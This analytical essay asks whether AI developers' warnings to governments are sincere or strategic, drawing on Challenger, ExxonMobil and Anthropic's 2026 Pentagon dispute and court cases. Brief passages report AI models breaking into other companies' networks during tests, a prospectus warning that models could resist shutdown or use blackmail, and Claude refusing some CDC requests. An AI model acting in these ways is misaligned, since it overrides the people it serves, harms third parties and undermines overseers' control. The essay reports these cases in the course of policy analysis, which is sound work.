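The call also went badly because of ordinary mistakes and poor communication. Thiokol's engineers hurried their charts to meet a deadline they had set themselves, and NASA's managers found errors in them. Nobody in Florida or Alabama knew that the engineers still objected after the break, and the engineers didn't know that people elsewhere expected NASA to cancel the launch. All but one of the engineers left the call expecting further damage to the boosters, not a catastrophe. After the accident,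 two investigators plotted temperature against damage for every flight, which nobody had thought to do on the night of the call, and found a clear relationship.

*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in the Marshall center history *Power to Explore*, also argues that the Commission oversimplified. According to the chapter, Marshall's managers had studied the joints and sincerely believed they were safe.

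The same history describes an earlier episode that looks more like a seller playing down a fault. In a 1977 test, a joint opened under pressure and leaked, but Thiokol called the test "a complete success" in its report. Two of Marshall's own engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, later called the design "completely unacceptable". Thiokol rejected their analysis, and Marshall's managers sided with the company. The Presidential Commission also found that Thiokol had not accepted what the early tests implied. Thiokol may have believed its own account, though. It blamed the leak on how many times the testers had pressurised the joint, and full test firings of the motor showed no leaks.

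Vaughan's argument is mainly about NASA, and the fact that NASA's managers followed its rules doesn't explain why Thiokol's managers changed their advice. She agrees that pressure over cost and schedule mattered, but thinks it shaped how people saw the evidence before they weighed costs and benefits. She also says that NASA's unusually harsh questions intimidated the contractor's staff. Dependence on a customer could also have shaped how Thiokol's managers saw the evidence, much as playing the motorcyclist or the driver changed what students believed about the lawsuit. If so, the managers would have been sincere when they said the evidence was inconclusive, even though they softened a warning that their engineers' evidence supported.

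### What the Pentagon wants to hear

Two of the documents The Intercept obtained indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said that these were drafts officials had released by mistake, and that the final contract contained no such provision. The Intercept has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, so it isn't neutral, but nobody disputes that the documents are real. If OpenAI and the Pentagon are right, the drafts show what somebody at the Pentagon wanted, but not that OpenAI agreed to it.

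The request for fewer refusals may have been partly reasonable. Models sometimes refuse harmless questions because of a single word, and an army medic who asks about gunshot wounds needs an answer. But developers also train models to refuse uses they think are dangerous. A buyer that wants as few refusals as possible is asking the developer to act less on its own judgement of risk, and a developer that agreed would find it awkward to keep warning about the same uses.

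Officials also show in public which warnings they welcome. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports a speech that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave to a defence-industry conference on 10 September. Michael helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic. A few days before the speech, Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had left Anthropic, had written that people inside the industry believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Michael called such fears a "doom loop" and said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could limit the harm. He also said the Pentagon needed to use AI software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way".

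Michael may simply have thought the prediction was wrong, as many people do. Coxon was also no longer speaking for a supplier, and he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. But Michael was addressing a defence industry audience, and an executive seeking Pentagon contracts could have concluded that the Pentagon would not welcome talk of extinction. Michael's speech is evidence of what the Pentagon prefers to hear, but it doesn't show that any developer kept quiet as a result.

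On 23 July 2025, nine days after the Pentagon announced its four AI awards, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told agencies to buy only language models that met the standards now written into the Pentagon's "unbiased AI" terms. If an agency ended a contract because the vendor had broken these terms and did not fix the problem, the vendor would have to pay for removing the model.

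The order governs what models write and doesn't forbid companies to report dangers, but it could discourage warnings about racial bias. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas that distort AI. A developer that found its model rating job applicants of one race unfairly would have to report this to officials who might see the report itself as ideological. But the order's demand for neutrality would also give the developer a reason to fix the fault.

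### What secrecy hides

The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality as its reasons for redacting parts of the contracts. The Intercept found that an amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, has an entirely redacted section called "System Oversight". The documents released for xAI and Google contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may have similar terms.

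A developer under such a contract could give the Pentagon a frank list of its model's failures or a reassuring one, and the public couldn't tell which. Even if officials learned everything they needed to know, Congress and outside researchers, who could press for changes, might not learn about the failures at all.

Secrecy can also keep bad news from the developer. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. Boisjoly could argue about the O-rings because he had inspected parts recovered from earlier flights. A developer that never learns how its model performed in a military operation lacks that kind of evidence, so it can fail to warn about a problem without hiding anything it knows.

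Employment contracts can silence individuals too. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms and said that it had never taken anyone's shares. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns about AI publicly.

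In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. Executives had told the staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI. OpenAI didn't allow military use of its models at the time of the break-in, so protecting Pentagon contracts can't have been the reason for its silence. Companies already have reasons to hide bad news from everyone. A government contract may add another, and may also bring classification rules that make leaking a crime.

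### Has military demand lowered the standard?

OpenAI's terms of use banned "military and warfare" applications until January 2024. Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance in 2025. These changes made the Pentagon's business possible, but they don't show that either company misreported a risk, because a company might change such a policy after sincerely coming to think that democracies need military AI.

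In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue more broadly that AI developers and AI safety organisations have weakened the standards by which governments judge dangerous technology. Both work at the AI Now Institute, and Khlaaf is the former OpenAI engineer who criticised the Pentagon's risk-forecasting contracts.

Chauncey Starr was a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. He distinguished between measuring a risk, which is a technical job, and deciding how much risk to accept, which in a democracy belongs to the public and its representatives. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in everyday life. A power station that exposed 50,000 people would then be allowed to cause at most five deaths a year on average,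 and engineers could check a design against that number.

No government or international body has agreed on a limit for how much risk from AI is acceptable. According to Khlaaf and West, developers have instead argued that the United States must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China, which makes harm to soldiers and civilians seem acceptable. Developers also use terms from safety engineering more loosely than engineers do. A "safety case", for example, traditionally means a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a company uses the phrase for something less demanding, a buyer may think that its model has met a standard it hasn't. Khlaaf and West conclude that the rush to adopt AI could weaken the country by leaving its military with systems that an enemy can exploit.

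If they are right, overstating one risk helps developers understate another. A model that sometimes misreads an intelligence report looks like a serious problem in peacetime, but a minor one compared with losing a war to China.

The nuclear history only partly supports Khlaaf and West's argument. Starr's limit was for civilian power stations. The weapons programme was less cautious. The United States exploded bombs in the open air over Nevada until 1962 and told people living nearby that they were in no danger. An arms race can lower safety standards, as Khlaaf and West fear, but it did so in Starr's time as well, so the Cold War isn't a reliable model of how a democracy should set them.

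The most direct evidence that standards have fallen would be the military accepting an AI system that failed tests older equipment had to pass. Toh and Ayoub found cuts in the Pentagon's own weapons testing that also suggest lower standards, but the Pentagon made those cuts, not AI developers, and they affected more than AI. Anthropic also complicates the argument, because it warned about China but still objected to fully autonomous weapons.

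People also disagree about what to compare a model with. Some would accept a model that does at least as well as the average person, but Khlaaf and West reject this standard for military uses because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Suppose human analysts misidentify five targets in every hundred and a model misidentifies two. These averages don't settle which is safer, though an officer could use them to argue that excluding the model would lead to more deaths. The analysts' mistakes are probably scattered, whereas every copy of the model may make the same mistake on the same day, and an enemy who discovers that mistake can cause it on purpose.

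### Warnings that leave no record

Suppose engineers at AI contractors write 40 memos about serious faults. Their managers disclose ten and withhold 30, one of which leaks. Outsiders would see ten disclosed warnings and one withheld, and might conclude that companies withhold about 9% of their bad news, when the true figure is 75%. The public record makes developers look more forthcoming than they are, because disclosed warnings are much easier to find than withheld ones.

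The Challenger engineers' objections became famous because the shuttle was lost. If the seals had held, NASA would have recorded another successful flight, and few people outside the two organisations would have heard about the call. But disasters can also make overruled engineers look right more often than they are, because nobody holds a public inquiry into a launch that engineers opposed and that went well.

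None of these AI cases is a documented example of a developer withholding a warning from a government to protect a contract. There is also some evidence of candour. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing, which was embarrassing for companies that wanted governments to trust them.

But the companies whose networks the models entered might have discovered the intrusions anyway, so staying silent would have been risky. In the contract example, hiding a defect was worthwhile only if the chance of exposure was below 29%. If a fault appears only on a classified network, there may be no victim who can complain in public and no outside researcher who can find it. A developer's openness when it expects to be caught is therefore weak evidence of what it would disclose about such a fault.

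## What happened when Anthropic's warnings met its Pentagon contract?

Anthropic told the Pentagon in advance that its models weren't fit for one of the uses the Pentagon wanted. The dispute that followed is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its files, including three months of emails between the two chief negotiators. In August, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts and ruled for Anthropic on most points in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A month later, an appeals court in Washington considered much the same events and ruled for the Pentagon.

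### From "all lawful uses" to the blacklist

Military and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon didn't treat them as a danger. It vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a top-secret clearance. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

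In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), Amodei wrote that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets with no human involved. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence and didn't object to them in principle. He said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

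His case against mass surveillance was mostly political. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. In the private talks, Anthropic had also raised a technical worry that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Tests could support or refute the warning behind the weapons exception, because it concerns a product. But the surveillance exception is mainly a view about what a democracy should allow, and an AI developer has no special expertise in that.

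Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 pm on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused in his statement of 26 February. He pointed out that Hegseth was treating the company as a danger in one threat and Claude as essential in the other, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

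At 3.47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out, and called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon.

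On 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memo explaining the risk. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two procurement laws. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March and filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one for each law.

### What the two sides said in private

Amodei and Michael had been emailing each other since 4 December. The emails became public at the end of June. Constantin (2026) concluded from them in *Anthropic* that the real dispute was over limits on how Claude could be used, not over access to it. The table compares what each man told the other side with what he said elsewhere.

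| Speaker | To the other side | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, on weapons | Claude can't yet do this reliably (emails) | Frontier models are "not reliable enough" (public statement, 26 February) |
| Amodei, on the Pentagon | "tremendous respect and deference" for its expertise (email, 15 January) | Much of its messaging is "straight up lies" (memo to staff, 27 February) |
| Hegseth | Anthropic's concerns are "understandable" (meeting, 24 February) | "arrogance and betrayal" (public post, 27 February) |
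| Michael | "I think we are very close here" (email, 4 March) | Anthropic is a "hostile party" (internal memo, 2 March) |

Amodei made the same claim about weapons in private and in public, as one would expect if he believed it. This is only modest evidence, since an email to a negotiator is also an attempt to persuade him. The memo to his staff, which dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater", is slightly better evidence because he wasn't writing for the Pentagon. If he had invented the reliability problem for publicity, he would have had little reason to complain to his employees that a competitor's safeguards were fake, though he may also have wanted to keep up their morale. He may have expected the memo to leak, which it did within a week.

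The Pentagon's position varied much more. Its designation of Anthropic was also a risk warning from a party with something to gain, and its private conduct gives reason to doubt that it believed the warning. Two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and hoped it would work. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If so, a signed agreement would not have made Claude safe to use, which undercuts any defense by Michael that a contract without restrictions would have removed the threat.

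### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael gave details in his memo and in later statements to the court. He said Anthropic's leaders stated at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic offered this as flexibility, but a commander with only minutes to act would have to wait for the company's answer, which would give it a say in the operation.

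Michael also cited two incidents. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when talking to another contractor, and in 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic said that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the operation. It also said that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that it then worked with the government to fix the problem.

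The Pentagon also makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on either incident. Nobody can fully inspect a language model, so its buyer has to trust its maker. If the maker disagrees with the buyer about acceptable uses, it might train that disagreement into the next version, and soldiers might discover this only in battle. On this view, elected leaders and the officers under them should decide, within the law, how the armed forces fight, and no company should be able to overrule them.

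Michael gave a blunter version on television on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that the company barred its software from battlefield management and weapons development. He asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". The bans he listed go beyond the two exceptions, but he may have been thinking of earlier terms, since Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks.

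The argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which both Amodei and Lin accepted it could do, but not for the wider measures. Keeping Claude out of weapons systems would protect operations from Anthropic's judgement, but stopping a shipbuilder from using Claude for payroll would not. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order to contractors.

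Anthropic also had little practical control. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude, or alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The two limits were promises in a contract, so the Pentagon could have broken them without Anthropic knowing.

Even if the Pentagon is right that Anthropic wanted influence over military decisions, the warning was not necessarily strategic. A company that sincerely believes its model will kill the wrong people has a reason to want a say in how an army uses it.

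### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled on Anthropic's designation under a 2010 law that covers the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging military systems. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with models already in use, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. Its remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, which Michael's memo linked to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by seeking to make a public example of a critic. She also found that it should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before designating it.

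The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard the case on the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to suspend the exclusion during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

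The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. It concluded that it was, citing the refusals at the health agency and Anthropic's doubts about a military operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she, unlike the majority, thought the 2018 law required malice by the supplier. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

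*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, is more critical. The firm points out that the majority relied partly on Anthropic's ability to train the model and, in theory, update it, which every developer can do. It asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills would also be a supply-chain risk.

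The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. majority accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech, but concluded that Hegseth had acted because the company refused a contract term. The court had already called the refusal the "impetus" for the determination in an April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin answered that the Pentagon had worked under the same limits for two years, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute.

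The dates don't show whether the punishment was for Amodei's refusal or for his public comments. He refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same public statement, and the punishment came the next day. Hegseth had made his threat two days before the statement, which suggests that he was responding to the refusal, but by then Amodei had already published an essay and given an interview about military AI. The language of the two posts on 27 February supports Lin's view, since an official who only wanted different contract terms would have had no need to mention "sanctimonious rhetoric".

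On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion stands in the meantime, but as of mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order that Steptoe says it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

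### What the refusal cost

An act that hurts a company shows sincerity only if an insincere company would have been unwilling to accept the same harm. The refusal hurt Anthropic but also brought it some benefits.

| Loss or gain | What happened | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement | Anthropic lost up to $200 million over two years | The ceiling is certain, but actual spending may have been far lower |
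| Business with defence contractors | Anthropic projected a loss of 50–100% if every measure stood | The company's own estimate; Lin blocked most of the measures on 26 March |
| Other government work | One partner replaced Claude on a Food and Drug Administration contract | Undisputed in court |
| Classified work | The Pentagon approved eight other companies and said it had moved two-thirds of its AI work off Claude | The second figure is the Pentagon's claim |
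| Consumer use | Claude topped Apple's list of free apps, and some ChatGPT users reportedly deleted it after OpenAI's deal | Harris and Cho don't say how much this was worth |
| Recruitment | Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic | It shows sympathy, but not that anyone changed jobs |

Anthropic described the damage differently to different audiences. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei assured readers on 5 March that the designation left the "vast majority" of customers unaffected. In court, the company said the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The two statements are compatible, because Amodei was describing the narrow letter of 4 March, while the court estimate assumed that Hegseth's much wider order would stand. A few large customers can also account for a lot of revenue.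 But both statements warrant caution, because Anthropic gave the reassuring one to customers and the alarming one to the judge.

Anthropic's sincerity should be judged by the cost it expected on 26 February. Suppose its managers thought there was a one-in-three chance that Hegseth would carry out his threat, and that this would cost the company $3 billion in a year. Refusing would also forfeit the Pentagon agreement, worth at most $100 million a year. The expected loss would then have been $1.1 billion, or about 8% of the company's annualised revenue at the time. An insincere company would have refused only if it expected to gain at least that much from the publicity.

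Anthropic might have gained commercially from the dispute. Its annualised revenue grew by about $33 billion between February and May, and a thirtieth of that growth would have covered what the dispute cost it. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. That is about 400 times the ceiling on the Pentagon agreement. Nobody knows how much of either sum was connected to the dispute. Planning the dispute for publicity would have been a large gamble on the public's reaction, a few months before Anthropic filed to list its shares.

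Anthropic may instead have been bluffing, hoping the Pentagon would back down. A bluffer usually gives in once the threat turns out to be real, and Anthropic didn't sign on 27 February or afterwards. But it kept negotiating. After reading Anthropic's latest draft, Michael wrote that the two sides were close, so one of them had probably changed its position. If Anthropic was about to accept weaker limits, its refusal is weaker evidence of how much it cared about the original ones.

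In his statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also given up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the figure is right, this cost more than losing the whole Pentagon agreement. The cutoff is weaker evidence of sincerity, though, because the American government approved of it, and a developer hoping for contracts might have thought the lost revenue worthwhile.

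### The export controls of June

Anthropic's other costly dispute with the government in 2026 concerned a danger the company itself had announced. In April it had limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners because of the model's hacking ability. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. It also released a related model, Fable 5, to the public, with protections that it said made the model safe for general use. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign access, which led Anthropic to switch both models off. The order lasted until 30 June.

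Anthropic's own warnings plausibly contributed to the order. The company had briefed senior officials at several agencies about Mythos before releasing it outside the company. In May, Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" because of its skill at finding and patching weaknesses. Anthropic had made much the same claim, and officials who believed the claim had an obvious reason to keep such models from foreign governments.

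But there is no proof of this. Harris and Cho describe the order without giving the department's reason for imposing or lifting it. Officials may have judged the danger for themselves, because the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos in April. The administration was already paying attention to the subject, since Trump had signed an order on 2 June setting up voluntary government evaluation of frontier models. It was also fighting Anthropic in court, and some officials may have welcomed another way to pressure the company.

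If the warnings did contribute, Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its newest models partly because of them. That counts against the theory that developers call their models dangerous to advertise them. The theory could still be right, however, since the same claims had helped to interest several government agencies in Mythos. Lin found it hard to understand why a government that considered Anthropic an intolerable risk would want to work with it on such a sensitive model.

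### What other contractors could learn

Lin thought Hegseth's announcement was aimed at other AI companies and defence contractors, because a public example works by deterring the people who see it. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment without findings or a hearing first. A group of 38 people working in AI said the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. More than a hundred of Anthropic's corporate customers had contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it.

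Anthropic made a similar argument in its October petition, claiming that the September ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also warned that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026).

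A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They had served in Republican and Democratic administrations, and included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. In passages quoted by MeriTalk, they called the designation a "sham process" whose justification came after the decision. They also wrote that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

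These are predictions, and most come from people who wanted Anthropic to win. None of the people making them names a company that has withheld a warning because of the case, though a company that did so would be unlikely to announce it. Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which shows that they were quiet about these uses before anyone was punished, possibly because they did not share the concerns.

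The lesson for contractors depends on which court is right about the Pentagon's motive. If the Pentagon punished Anthropic for speaking publicly, as Lin found, the safe course is to raise problems in private or not at all. The public would then hear fewer warnings but could trust them more, because the developers who gave them would be taking a risk. If the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term, a developer can safely publish alarming essays as long as it accepts the Pentagon's terms. Those essays would be little evidence of the developer's sincerity, because it would risk nothing by publishing them.

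Events since February fit the second possibility better. Amodei has kept warning about AI in general, other developers' leaders have joined him in calling for a slower pace, and Anthropic still won its October agreement with the General Services Administration. But general warnings may also carry some risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. majority found it significant that Anthropic had expressed concerns about the government's "AI-first" strategy. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a group aligned with Trump cited the company's statements about the dangers of frontier AI in arguing against rehearing its case. When Lin asked whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

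Anthropic's refusal is fairly good evidence that its leaders cared about the two limits. It doesn't show that they were right about the weapons, and it is poor evidence of whether the company's other warnings were sincere. Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, but it risked nothing comparable when Amodei put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. His warnings about China carried even less risk with the Pentagon, which already agreed with them. An executive could be honest about the faults of a model he sells today and still exaggerate how close a Chinese competitor is.

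## What evidence would tell a strategic warning from a sincere one?

An outsider can't observe what an executive believes, but sincere and strategic speakers should behave differently in ways that leave a record. The table lists six such differences.

| Test | A sincere speaker | A strategic speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Gave the warning before there was anything to gain from it | Starts when a contract, a law or a share sale is in prospect |
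| Private speech | Tells colleagues much the same thing | Is calmer or more alarmed in private |
| Consistency | Describes the same danger to investors, officials and the public | Changes the danger to suit the audience |
| Cost | Gives up money or time that an insincere speaker would keep | Changes nothing expensive |
| Remedy | Asks for rules that would hold back its own work | Asks for rules that mainly burden others |
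| Contract changes | Gives the same warnings after winning or losing a government customer | Drops warnings that no longer pay |

A speaker can pass a test of sincerity on one danger and fail it on another, so warnings about rival states, future AI and the speaker's own products need separate checks.

### Did the warning come before the interest?

Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligent AI before he worked in the industry. Alexander points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei debated strategy with several people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write at length about the danger. Amodei says he joined the field in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016. In July 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared a race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate. In September 2026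 he called for a joint slowdown, a stronger version of an idea he had held for nine years. He had no company of his own for the first four of those years.

Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and OpenAI didn't launch until December. But he proposed an AI project to Musk in May, so he may have had one in mind when he wrote the post.

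Musk tweeted in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, more than a year before he helped found OpenAI and almost nine years before he founded xAI. He had already invested in two AI companies, including DeepMind, though he said he did so to keep an eye on the technology.

The test is hardest to apply to Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and gave his best-known warnings later. His co-founder Shane Legg had discussed the dangers in a 2008 doctoral thesis. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly insisted on an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. Those conditions suggest that they took the dangers seriously, but by then they already had a financial stake in the company.

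The main confounder is that belief in the danger may have created the commercial interest. Someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity must also think it will be very powerful, which is a good reason to start an AI company. The early statements make it unlikely that these men invented the danger to sell a product, but they don't show that the men still believe in it or think it is as large as they now say. An early warning can also be useful to the speaker, since fear of AI helped OpenAI attract its first donors and researchers.

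None of these early statements is about China. The race that Amodei described in 2017 was between companies, and he wanted them to cooperate. The statements are evidence that warnings about future AI are sincere, but not that warnings about a rival state are. Those became prominent after the developers had models to sell and export rules to influence. Warnings about defects in a company's own product can't pass the test, because the company has an interest in the product as soon as it exists.

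### Do they say the same thing in private?

The oil company ExxonMobil is the best-documented case of an industry's private forecasts differing from its public claims. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the scientists predicted warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, about the same as academic and government researchers. Yet in 1999 the company's chief executive dismissed climate projections as based on unproven models or speculation.

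An earlier study, published by Supran and Oreskes in 2017, compared what ExxonMobil said about climate change in different kinds of document. The company accepted that people were warming the climate in about 80% of its internal documents, and its scientists did so in 83% of their peer-reviewed papers. In its newspaper advertorials, the company accepted this in only 12% and expressed doubt in 81%. ExxonMobil says its critics have drawn the wrong conclusions from its research. The scientists' papers were public, so the company was not keeping its findings secret, but it was telling newspaper readers something different from what it told specialists.

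ExxonMobil's internal forecasts were more alarming than its public statements, which is an example of risk suppression. If a developer were engaged in threat inflation, its internal forecasts would be less alarming than its public warnings.

Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI is the best source so far of internal documents about AI. In a May 2015 email, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Musk agreed when Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote in January 2016 that the organisation should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, though sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

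These emails broadly match what the founders were saying publicly about the danger. They differ on openness, which OpenAI publicly presented as a principle but Sutskever described in his email partly as a way to attract staff. Amodei's court-released emails to the Pentagon also match his public position on autonomous weapons. But none of these documents contains a dated internal estimate, like ExxonMobil's projections, that somebody could later check.

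Colleagues at the same company can also disagree. Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, gave executives a presentation on how a coalition of AI developers might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. In a New Yorker account that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Brockman is now OpenAI's president, and in November 2026 he signed its call for limits on superintelligence. If Hedley's memory is accurate, Brockman cared more about competing than about averting an arms race in 2017, but he may have changed his mind after nine years and several alarming incidents.

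Recent reporting suggests that employees of AI companies are more alarmed in private than their companies are in public. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites earlier reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this, acknowledging that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule. If the reports are right, it is hard to argue that the companies are spreading a fear that nobody inside them shares. A customer such as the Pentagon might instead wonder whether the companies were telling it everything their engineers thought.

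The main problem with private evidence is selection. Worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter, and "many" employees could mean 50 people or 2,000. Lawyers look for documents that help their side. Executives who expect a lawsuit write fewer frank emails, though an oil company's scientists probably worried less about lawsuits in 1977. A private message may also be a sales pitch, as Altman's to Musk partly was.

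### Does the company tell investors the same thing?

Outsiders can compare Anthropic's warnings with its prospectus, which carries legal liability. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the filing is 335 pages long, so risks take up more than a quarter of it. Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares technology companies' filings and finds that Anthropic's risk section is the longest, at about 69,800 words, against 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. But length is weak evidence of what the company believes, because lawyers have good reason to add more risks.

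The contents of the prospectus are more useful. It says that models could resist being shut down or resort to blackmail to stay in operation. Nolan also cites its warning that a catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, and its acknowledgement that people inside Anthropic share the concern about existential risk. Amodei's public warnings cover much the same dangers. If he had been frightening officials with stories that he didn't expect investors to believe, the prospectus would probably have been less alarming.

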